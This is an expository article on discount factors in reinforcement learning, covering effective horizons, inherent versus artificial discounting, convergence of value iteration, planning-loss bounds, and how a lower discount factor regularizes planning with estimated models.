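# Discount factors chosen for tractability, and what they do to an agent's goals

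## What does a discount factor do, and when does it express a real preference?

A discount factor is a number, from 0 up to 1, that makes a decision-maker count a later reward for less than an earlier reward of the same size. Economists use discount factors to compare money now with money in ten years. Computer scientists and control engineers use them in many methods for choosing long sequences of actions, especially in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The usual symbol is γ (gamma). Sometimes γ represents a fact about the problem, such as an interest rate or the chance that a machine breaks down. Often, though, the designer chose the value because the algorithm ran well with it, and the resulting agent behaves as if the future mattered less, whether or not the designer thinks it does.

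### Rewards, policies and value

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. At each time step, the agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

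The following example adds numbers to a small MDP from Denis (2019), *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor with 101 positions. Staying there gives a reward of 0.05 per step. Staying at the right end, 100 steps away, gives a reward of 1 per step. The positions in between give no reward. One policy is to always stay put, and another is to walk to the right end and stay there.

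Ranking the two policies takes a single number for each. Total reward is the obvious candidate, but nothing ever ends the process, so both totals are infinite and the comparison fails. Discounting repairs this by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. The value of a policy from a given state is then

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step from now and so on, and E stands for the average over whatever randomness the MDP contains. If no reward is larger than R, the sum cannot exceed R/(1−γ), so it is finite for any γ below 1. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. (Averaging the reward per step also gives finite numbers, and leads to a rather different theory.) *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls discounting a simple and elegant way to keep the measure bounded, and then warns the reader to verify that it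 is appropriate to the problem at all.

### How far ahead does 0.99 look?

The weights γ^k never reach zero, but past a certain delay they are too small to change most decisions. The usual measure of this delay is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps. A reward at exactly that distance still carries a bit more than a third of its full weight, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff.

| γ | Effective horizon | The same horizon at 15 decisions a second | Weight on a reward 100 steps away |
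|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.7 seconds | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 seconds | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 67 seconds | 90% |

Atari 2600 video games are a common test bed for reinforcement learning. The console draws 60 frames a second, as *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains, and the agent normally makes a new decision every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. Most work on these games set γ to 0.99, according to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), so those agents looked only about seven seconds ahead in games that last minutes.

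A discount factor is almost meaningless without the step length. OpenAI's system for the strategy game Dota 2 acted every 0.133 seconds, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives its horizon in seconds, as the step length divided by 1−γ. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon was about 180 seconds. That is some 27 times as long as the horizon of a typical Atari agent with γ = 0.99, although the two discount factors differ by less than 0.01.

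*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) separates "algorithmic time", which counts steps, from physical time, and rescales γ whenever the step length changes so that the physical horizon stays the same. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, did this for a simulated engine in which detonation waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. They chose a physical horizon T and set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between decisions. For one family of controllers, T was fixed at 10 time units and Δt ranged from 0.25 to 8, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2 even though the horizon didn't change. Another controller acted every 10 units with a horizon of 100, so its γ was 0.9, which is lower than 0.975 even though its horizon was ten times longer.

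### When γ belongs to the problem

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call discounting inherent when γ is part of the description of the environment. For example, if money grows at interest rate i per step, a unit of money one step from now is worth 1/(1+i) today, so γ = 1/(1+i). At 5 percent interest a year, with one-year steps, γ is about 0.95.

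Impatience is another reason to discount. Some people prefer to have a good thing sooner, and an agent that acts for them should arguably respect that. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a more formal reading from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which impatience is less a preference for early rewards than a wish that what happens in any finite stretch of time should still count for something against an infinite future.

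Random termination takes more explaining, but it gives γ a meaning that one can check against the world. Suppose that after every step the process has a constant chance 1−γ of ending for good, whatever the agent does. Then the chance that it is still running k steps from now is γ^k. Now take an agent with no time preference at all, which only wants the largest expected total before the end. It has to weight each reward by the probability of being around to collect it, and so

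E[ total reward until termination ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The right-hand side is the discounted value from before. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, derive the identity and conclude that geometric discounting is a coarse model of a finite lifetime. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is also the expected lifetime in steps. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even calls it a mistake to describe the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon.

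The identity holds only if the chance of ending is the same at every step, in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ may misdescribe termination that depends on the agent's state or action. If a robot is more likely to break on the stairs than in the hall, it is better to add a "broken" state with no reward and no exit, and let the planner calculate the risk of taking the stairs.

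*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the termination rate is constant but unknown, averaging over a plausible spread of rates gives weights that fall hyperbolically, much more slowly than γ^k in the long run. For one such spread, with an average rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 1 in 11, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 if the rate is known to be 1 percent. The chance is higher because the rate may be well below average, and an agent still running after 1,000 steps probably had a low rate all along. So even a designer who discounts because of a real hazard may have no good reason to use one fixed γ.

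If γ is read as the probability that a process continues for another step, realistic values can be very close to 1. Reinhardt and colleagues consider an industrial process that takes one decision an hour and has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998, an effective horizon of about 56 years. Setting γ to 0.99 would instead imply an expected life of 100 hours. They note that reading the discount as a return on investment also puts γ extremely close to 1.

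### When γ belongs to the method

Dewanto and Gallagher use the term artificial discounting for cases where the environment has no discounting of its own and γ is part of the solution method. Atari games, for example, end by themselves and the player's score is a plain sum, so the true γ is 1, as *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) observes. Lower values still often produce better players. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent trained with γ = 0.9 scored 15 percent higher than one trained with the default 0.99. The lower γ does not express a preference for early points, since late points add just as much to the score.

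None of the inherent readings justifies 0.99 here. At 15 decisions a second, it amounts to an interest rate of about 16 percent per second, or to a belief that the game will end in seven seconds on average. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the factor should ideally come from the task, but that practitioners lower it to make learning with neural networks more stable, which makes its meaning less clear.

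There is some disagreement about how serious a problem discounting is. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call it "a kind of mathematical hack" and consider it dangerous in robotics. They give an example with costs in place of rewards. A robot stands at position 0 on a line, its goal is position 5, and a step taken from position x costs x+1. Walking to the goal costs 1+2+3+4+5 = 15, with no further cost after arrival. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite. With γ = 0.9, however, pushing forever has a discounted cost of 10 and walking to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at the wall. This happens even though the goal is only five steps away and the effective horizon is ten.

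Reinhardt and colleagues view discounting more favorably and say it has a clear practical meaning, which is the agent's finite lifetime. But the two positions are closer than they sound, because for most durable machines a realistic lifetime implies a γ so near 1 that a value like 0.9 or 0.99 must have been chosen for some other reason.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the goal and is used to judge the final policy, from the guidance discount factor, which the designer gives to the planning algorithm. The problem determines the evaluation factor, but the designer can set the guidance factor lower. Inherent discounting is part of the evaluation factor, while artificial discounting usually enters through the guidance factor. This distinction doesn't settle what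 the evaluation factor should be when the goal contains no discounting. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses a value high enough to yield the policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

### Stay or walk

In the corridor, staying gives a reward of 0.05 per step forever, for a discounted return of 0.05/(1−γ). Walking gives nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step forever, for a return of γ^100/(1−γ). The denominators cancel when we compare the two, so in general, with a reward of ε for staying and a walk of H steps, staying has the higher return exactly when ε > γ^H.

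With ε = 0.05 and H = 100, the agent switches from staying to walking near γ = 0.970. At γ = 0.95, staying is worth 1.0 and walking 0.12, so it stays for good. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 5 and walking 36.6, so it walks. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is only about 34 steps at the switch, a third of the length of the walk. Rewards beyond that horizon can still change what the agent does if they are large enough, and here the far reward is twenty times the near one.

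Jumps like this also occur in less artificial settings. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that pursues reward alone with one that also gives credit for gathering information. On a simulated bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs), the two behaved identically at γ = 0.9, each making about two observations. At 0.99, the information-gathering planner's success rate was 22 percentage points higher. The change came abruptly between 0.95 and 0.99.

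Which choice the designer of the corridor wanted may depend on whether the agent can break down. Denis finds it hard to see any reason but laziness to prefer staying. That seems right if nothing can go wrong, because the walker has collected more in total than the stayer from the 106th step on, and leads by 900 to 50 after 1,000 steps. But if the agent really has a 5 percent chance of breaking down after every step, it would survive the walk only about six times in a thousand, and staying gives the higher expected total reward. In both cases γ is 0.95 and the agent stays, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it is being sensible or short-sighted.

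If the agent stays and the designer agrees that it would never have got there, γ expresses a fact or a preference. If the designer objects and tries 0.99 instead, the original γ expressed neither, because the designer was judging the agent by another standard. In Denis's example, eating candy before bed is optimal for a child who counts only the present moment, and a parent who objects is evaluating the child's policy with a larger γ.

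In some cases it is less clear whether the discount factor expresses a real preference. Zhao describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. Without discounting it has no reason to hurry, but with γ below 1 the reward is worth less the longer the agent takes. Many designers would want the agent to hurry, and might say that γ expresses this preference, but it may not match how much they value speed. At γ = 0.99 the agent will take a shortcut that saves ten steps even if this lowers its chance of ever arriving from 100 to 91 percent. A designer who wants speed but would refuse that trade would do better to add a per-step penalty to the reward.

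In the corridor, a designer who evaluates with 0.99 but plans with 0.95 gets a policy worth 5 when one worth 36.6 was available. With 101 states and a perfect model, planning with 0.99 fixes this and takes very little extra computation. On larger problems, each increase in the guidance factor requires more computation and data.

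## Why does discounting make planning and learning easier?

Most standard methods for solving MDPs rely on γ being below 1, and they slow down as it gets closer to 1. The simplest benefit of discounting is that it keeps total rewards finite, so policies can be compared, as in the corridor example.

### Value iteration

To find an optimal policy, it is enough to know the optimal value of each state, meaning the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from there. Value iteration computes these values by repeated correction. It starts with any guess v, however bad, and replaces the value of every state s with

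(Bv)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. This step is called the Bellman update. The new value is the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the average value of the states that action can lead to. The optimal values are the only ones the update leaves unchanged.

To see why repeating the update works, take two guesses v and w that differ by at most D in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same under both, so only the average next value differs. An average of differences can't exceed the largest of them, so this gap is at most D, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to γD. If no action's score changes by more than γD, the best score doesn't either. Therefore

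max over s of |(Bv)(s) − (Bw)(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |v(s) − w(s)|

Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. Let w be the optimal values, so that an estimate's distance from w is its error. Each sweep through the states multiplies the error by at most γ, so k sweeps multiply it by at most γ^k. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999.

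At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out. Consider a machine with no choices that alternates between state A, which gives a reward of 1, and state B, which gives 0. Starting from zero, undiscounted value iteration gives A and B the values (1, 0), then (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The values grow forever, and the difference between them keeps alternating between 1 and 0. At γ = 0.9 they converge to 5.26 and 4.74. Evaluating a fixed policy by solving linear equations also becomes harder at γ = 1, because the equations no longer have a unique solution. Adding the same constant to every value leaves them just as true as before.

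Policy iteration, a common alternative, switches between evaluating the current policy and improving it. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here too, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about ten times as large.

### How deep does a planner have to search?

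Value iteration visits every state, which is hopeless when there are more states than a computer can store. The usual alternative is to search forward from the current state, and discounting tells the planner when it can stop. If R is again the largest reward, the rewards from step τ onward add at most

γ^τ R + γ^(τ+1) R + … = γ^τ R/(1−γ)

To keep this below some tolerated error ε, the planner needs a depth of

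τ ≥ ln( R / ((1−γ)ε) ) / ln(1/γ)

If ε is 1 percent of the largest possible total, the required depth is 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

A finite depth can still be impractical to search in full. With only two actions per step, there are about 18 trillion action sequences of length 44, and about 10^138 of length 459. Tree-search algorithms such as UCT therefore sample sequences instead of listing them all. Jiang and colleagues report that designers usually set UCT's depth to 1/(1−γ), which is well short of the depths above. At γ = 0.99, rewards beyond that cutoff can make up 37 percent of the largest possible total.

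In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the best policy is to walk to the right end. But a search that counts only the first 100 rewards assigns walking a value of zero, because the first reward at the right end is the 101st. An agent that replans this way at every step stays at the left end forever. Walking has the higher value only once the search reaches a depth of 110. So a depth limit can make an agent more short-sighted than its discount factor does, and someone who checks only γ would miss this.

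Designers can search less deeply if they add an estimate of the remaining value at the cutoff. If the estimate is wrong by at most α, a full search to depth τ reduces the error to at most γ^τ α, by the contraction argument. But small errors in value can still lead to poor actions. According to *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, an agent that looks one step ahead with such an estimate loses at most 2γα/(1−γ) compared with the optimal policy. If α is 1 percent of the largest possible total, an agent with γ = 0.9 loses at most 18 percent of that total. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198 percent, which guarantees nothing, and the agent must search about 240 steps ahead to bring it down to 18 percent. The notes describe the one-step bound as probably loose.

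Actual problems are often much easier than these worst cases. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks, including Atari games. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead and assuming that it would act at random from then on. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51. (Their "effective horizon" measures how much lookahead a problem requires, and isn't 1/(1−γ).) They used γ = 1 and ran the random continuations to the end of the episode, so distant rewards counted in full. A shallow search can therefore work without a discounted goal if the values at the cutoff are informative enough.

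### Less noise, but some systematic error

Discounting also helps an agent that has no model and learns directly from experience, such as one trained with a policy-gradient method. These methods estimate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the reward, then change the parameters in the direction that looks better. It is hard to work out which actions led to which rewards, because an action may influence rewards thousands of steps later, when most of the variation in reward comes from chance and other actions.

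*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) presents an algorithm called GPOMDP, which keeps a running record of which parameter changes would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the old record by a factor β between 0 and 1, adds the latest action, and weights the updated record by the reward that just arrived. β is only part of the method, because the goal is undiscounted average reward per step.

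A lower discount factor β reduces noise. If every reward contains independent noise with variance 1, the noise in a discounted sum has variance 1 + β² + β⁴ + … = 1/(1−β²), which is 5.3 at β = 0.9 and 50 at β = 0.99. Errors in real rewards are often correlated, which can increase the variance further. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter et al., 2001) gives the variance of the gradient estimate as proportional to 1/(1−β)², while Baxter and Bartlett cite a milder rate of roughly 1/(1−β). Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the variance by a hundred or by ten, depending on which rate applies, and the learner needs about that many times more experience to average the noise away.

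Discounting also biases the gradient estimate, meaning that it introduces an error that doesn't average out. This bias is proportional to (1−β) times the mixing time, where β is the discount factor and the mixing time is roughly how many steps pass before the starting state stops affecting where the process is. A horizon of 100 steps misses very little of an action's consequences if the mixing time is five steps, but most of them if it is 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* demonstrates the trade-off on a problem with three states, small enough to calculate the true gradient for comparison. With a larger β, the estimates fluctuated more, but the error that remained after long runs was smaller.

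Kakade (2001), in *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*, proved that the biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem. Collecting more data therefore makes the learner follow the discounted gradient more accurately, but doesn't bring it closer to the average-reward gradient. Kakade also bounded how much average reward the learner can lose this way, and the bound again depends on how β compares with the mixing time.

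As γ approaches 1, the data needed for learning can grow faster than the computation needed for planning. Allamigeon and colleagues cite model-free learning methods whose data requirements scale as 1/(1−γ)³, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as much data, compared with ten times as many rounds of policy iteration when the model is known. Some of the increase arises because the guarantee uses a fixed absolute error, while the values grow with 1/(1−γ).

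### No need to know how the states connect

Value iteration with γ below 1 works on any finite MDP, but methods that maximize average reward usually require assumptions about which states the agent can reach and keep returning to. A common assumption is that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under any fixed policy, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. Each policy then has a single long-run average reward for the algorithm to find.

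This assumption fails even in the corridor, where the policy "stay if you are at either end" has a long-run average of 0.05 from the left end and 1 from the right. In larger problems the assumption is hard to check because it must hold for every policy, and 50 states with two actions each already allow about 10^15 policies. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) cites a proof that checking it is NP-hard even with a fully known model, so a fast general test probably doesn't exist.

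They also point out that average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose an agent at the left end stays with probability 0.9999 and otherwise sets off for the right end, where it remains. It will get there eventually, so its long-run average reward is 1, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never leaves. A learner that improves its policy in small steps gets little guidance from a jump like this. At γ = 0.99, the same change in policy raises the discounted value only from 5 to 5.3.

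Average reward is tractable too. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming finds average-optimal policies efficiently when the model is known. But they object that nearly all recent algorithms for finding such policies make strong assumptions about the problem's structure, while the discounted methods make none.

### What does a shorter horizon cost if the model is exact?

Suppose that the planner has a perfect model and that γ is lower than the evaluation factor γeval only to save computation. Jiang and colleagues bound the resulting planning loss as follows. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and R. For any fixed policy, switching from γ to γeval can't lower its value, since every weight stays the same or goes up. The value can rise by at most

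G = Σ (γeval^t − γ^t) R = R/(1−γeval) − R/(1−γ) = (γeval−γ) / ((1−γeval)(1−γ)) × R

Let π* be the best policy under γeval and π the one that the planner finds with γ. Writing V with a subscript for the factor used to evaluate the policy,

V_γeval(π*) ≤ V_γ(π*) + G ≤ V_γ(π) + G ≤ V_γeval(π) + G

The middle inequality holds because π is the best policy under γ. The planning loss is therefore at most G. (If some rewards are negative and the task never ends, adding a constant to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing which policy is best. R is then the spread between the highest and lowest reward.)

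For γeval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound on the loss is 100 − 10 = 90, and no policy can be worth more than 100. Some problems come close to this bound. For example, a planner might face a one-time choice between two contracts. One pays 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing forever, and the other pays nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the planner takes the first. At γeval = 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the loss is 86.4, even though the seven-step delay is shorter than the planner's effective horizon of ten steps.

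The contracts are so costly because the choice is permanent. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied which features of an MDP keep the loss small. *On shallow planning under partial observability* restates one of their bounds, which uses two quantities:

- The value-function variation κ is the largest difference in value between any two states, when the agent plans with γ and is evaluated with γ. It can be anything from 0 to R/(1−γ).
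- The action variation δ measures how much the choice of action can affect the next state. I​t is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state, and ranges from 0 (no influence) to 2 (the actions lead to entirely different states).

The planner's policy is already the best one under γ. A more far-sighted policy can beat it only by reaching better states later on, which requires that some states are better than others and that actions affect which ones the agent reaches. With d = δ/2, the bound is

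loss ≤ κ × (γeval−γ)/(1−γeval) × d/(1−γeval(1−d))

For the same discount factors and R = 1, it gives these values:

| d | κ = 10 (the maximum) | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

The top left entry is the general bound from before. Reducing κ lowers the bound proportionally, but reducing d does very little until d is around 1−γeval, or 0.01 here. Even if each action shifts the next state's probabilities by only 10 percent, an agent that makes such choices for 100 steps can end up almost anywhere.

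In practice, the most useful question is probably whether the agent can undo its mistakes. If it can get from any state to any other within k steps, κ is at most kR, because at worst it receives no reward on the way. For k = 2, the loss in the example is at most 18, however much control the agent has. With the contracts, the agent has no way back, and κ takes its maximum value of 10.

At the other extreme, if actions have no effect on later states, d is 0 and even a planner with γ = 0 loses nothing. *On shallow planning under partial observability* gives the example of a recommender system in which today's recommendation doesn't change how users respond to later ones. The paper also tightens the bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree, so the loss is zero if they never disagree. *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven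 MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) similarly points out that some problems involve no real trade-off between now and later, so a low γ gives optimal behaviour even for a long-term goal.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari proved that some of their bounds are tight, and their experiments on randomly generated MDPs agreed with the qualitative predictions. The bound with κ and δ also takes little computation, because κ comes from the short-horizon solution the planner has already computed and δ comes from the transition probabilities. A designer can therefore check how much a lower γ might reduce performance without solving the long-horizon problem, as long as those probabilities are correct.

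## Why can a shorter horizon give better plans when the world model is inaccurate?

A planner usually has to estimate the true transition probabilities from a limited record of what happened when an agent tried each action. In 2015, Jiang and colleagues showed that with an estimated model, planning with a guidance factor below the evaluation factor can produce a better policy than planning with the evaluation factor itself, even with unlimited computation.

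### Planning as if the estimates were true

The simplest way to use an estimated model is certainty-equivalence planning. The planner counts how often each action led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the policy that would then be optimal.

For example, suppose a machine has two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B. In X, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.8. In Y, A gives 0.2 and B gives 0. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be X or Y, so the best policy is to always take A. The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and it has seen each action only twice in each state.

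Suppose the model's estimates for Y are right. In 5 out of 16 cases, chance alone makes B look more likely than A to lead from X back to X. A planner with γ = 0.99 then takes B in X and gives up 0.2 in reward on every visit, even though B is no more likely than A to lead back there. Evaluated with a discount factor of 0.99, its policy is worth about 50, compared with 60 for always taking A.

How often the planner makes this mistake depends on γ. Below 0.28 it never does, because even the most misleading sample doesn't make the later benefit of B look large enough to justify giving up 0.2 now. At γ = 0.4 it takes B in 1 case out of 16, at 0.6 in 3 out of 16, and from about 0.67 upward in 5 out of 16. With 100 samples of each action, it almost never makes the mistake at any γ.

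A low γ does no harm here because the actions don't actually affect the next state. If B really did keep the agent in X, a planner with γ = 0 would still take A and lose about 20.

The same problem occurs in supervised learning, where a program fits a model to labelled examples. If it has few examples and a very large set of models to choose from, it tends to pick one that fits the noise in those examples and does badly on new ones. This is overfitting, and a restriction or penalty that prevents it is a regularizer. Jiang and colleagues apply the analogy to planning. The observed transitions correspond to the training examples, the policies the planner might choose to the set of models, and computing the optimal policy of the estimated MDP to picking the best fit. They still had to prove that lowering γ shrinks the set of policies.

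### How many policies can a planner end up with?

Fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the transition probabilities vary. Call a policy available at γ if it is optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. A planner with that γ can only choose available policies, whatever data it sees. In their Theorem 1, Jiang and colleagues proved the following:

- At γ = 0, exactly one policy is available, as long as every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
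- Raising γ never removes a policy. Any policy available at γ is also available at every larger discount factor below 1.
- For γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies are available, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This requires that the best immediate reward in some state is lower than in another.

In the machine with X and Y, only one of the four policies is available when γ is below 0.2, and all four are available once γ reaches 0.25. For larger problems, the paper describes |A|^(|S|−2) as "almost all" of the |A|^|S| policies. This slightly overstates the share when there are few actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, the theorem guarantees 256 of the 1,024 policies.

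The result for γ = 0 is immediate, since a planner that ignores the future takes the action with the highest immediate reward and doesn't need a model at all. It is less obvious that raising γ never removes a policy. Suppose that a policy is optimal at γ in some MDP. The proof has to find another MDP, with the same rewards, in which this policy is optimal at a larger factor γ′. It does so by slowing the original MDP down. At each step, the agent now stays where it is with probability α, and moves as before with probability 1−α. Under γ′, the value of any fixed policy in the slower MDP satisfies

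V′(s) = r(s) + γ′ [ α V′(s) + (1−α) × average of V′ over the original next states ]

where r(s) is the immediate reward of the policy's action in s. Moving the V′(s) on the right to the left and dividing by 1−γ′α gives

V′(s) = r(s)/(1−γ′α) + [ γ′(1−α)/(1−γ′α) ] × average of V′ over the original next states

The factor in square brackets now acts as a discount factor, and setting α = (1−γ/γ′)/(1−γ) makes it equal to γ. The equation is then the same as for the original MDP, except that every reward is larger by a factor of (1−γ)/(1−γ′). Every policy's value is larger by the same factor, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

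For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is 10/11. The agent spends 11 steps in each state on average, and each policy is worth ten times as much as before. The construction doesn't work in reverse, because an MDP can't make more than one move per step.

For γ near 1, the proof takes almost any policy and builds an MDP in which that policy is optimal. An agent that follows the policy reaches the state with the highest reward and stays there, while an agent that deviates gets stuck in a state with lower reward. Once γ is high enough, the permanent difference in reward between these two states outweighs any immediate reward, so following the policy is best. The policy must take the best immediate action in the two states where the agent can get stuck, which is why the exponent is |S|−2.

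The theorem doesn't establish whether the number of available policies grows gradually or jumps as γ increases, and γ would be a poor regularizer if it jumped. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues estimated the growth for random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They kept drawing new transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number grew gradually, and their fitted curve rises from 1 policy at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This is far fewer than 256, presumably because random draws almost never produce an MDP as contrived as the one in the proof.

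### A bound with two opposed terms

Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on the planning loss. Assume that the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has n samples of every state-action pair. Write H = 1/(1−γeval) for the effective horizon of the evaluation factor and h = 1/(1−γ) for that of the guidance factor. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ (H − h) R + 2h²R × √( ln(2 |S| |A| |Π| / δ) / (2n) )

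where |Π| is the number of policies available at γ. The term (H − h)R is the previous section's bound for an exact model, the cost of being short-sighted. It shrinks as γ rises. The other term is the cost of planning with wrong probabilities, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

The model-error term comes from a short chain of steps:

1. Suppose that the planner picks one policy although another is better at γ. The chosen policy must look at least as good in the estimated model, so the model overrates it, underrates the better one, or both. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in the value of any available policy.
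2. Errors in value build up from errors in single steps. The total is at most h times the largest one-step error.
3. Each one-step error is the gap between an average of n samples and its true mean, and the samples lie in a range no wider than hR. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an average is likely to stray.
4. The limit has to hold for every state, action and available policy at once, which brings in |S|, |A| and |Π|.

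The two factors of h come from steps 2 and 3. For 10 states, 2 actions, γeval = 0.99, R = 1, δ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples of every pair, the bound takes the following values if all 1,024 policies count as available:

| γ | Effective horizon | Short-sightedness term | Model-error term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 1.6 | 91.6 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 17.9 | 84.5 |
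| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 160.8 | 160.8 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of about 31 steps, less than a third of the evaluation horizon. Doubling that horizon takes four times as much data, and moving the lowest point to γ = 0.99 takes about a million samples of every state-action pair.

The bound is nearly useless for predicting the actual loss. No policy can be worth more than 100 here, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 84.5 rules out very little, and the bound of 160.8 rules out nothing. With 25 samples per pair, which is more typical of small experiments, the bound is above 100 at every γ.

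The number of policies also matters less in the formula than the analogy with overfitting suggests, because it appears inside a logarithm and a square root. Going from 1 policy to 1,024 increases the model-error term by 47 percent, whereas going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred through the factor h². With only one policy, the planner can't choose wrongly, so model error causes no actual loss, but the term is still 109 at γ = 0.99. Most of the term's growth with γ therefore comes from errors accumulating over a longer horizon.

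The theorem explains the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size. Later papers agree that the bound is loose. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, warn that it may not have the same shape as the true loss, and Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the short-sightedness term usually very loose in practice. *On shallow planning under partial observability* attributes the looseness to the bound ignoring the MDP's structure, and replaces it with one that also uses value-function variation and action variation, which is smaller if the model is accurate enough.

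Theorem 2 also assumes that the planner knows the rewards. If it has to estimate them too, counting policies no longer works, since every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, whatever the value of γ. Jiang and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a set of functions can match random signs. They prove a bound of the same form, with a complexity term in place of the policy count. In 10,000 random MDPs, this complexity rose steadily with γ, but they didn't prove that it always does.

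### Random MDPs

The experiments are better evidence about the size of the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory recorded 10 steps of an agent acting at random, so the datasets averaged between 2.5 and 25 samples for each of the 20 state-action pairs. They then planned with guidance factors from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every policy in the true MDP with γeval = 0.99.

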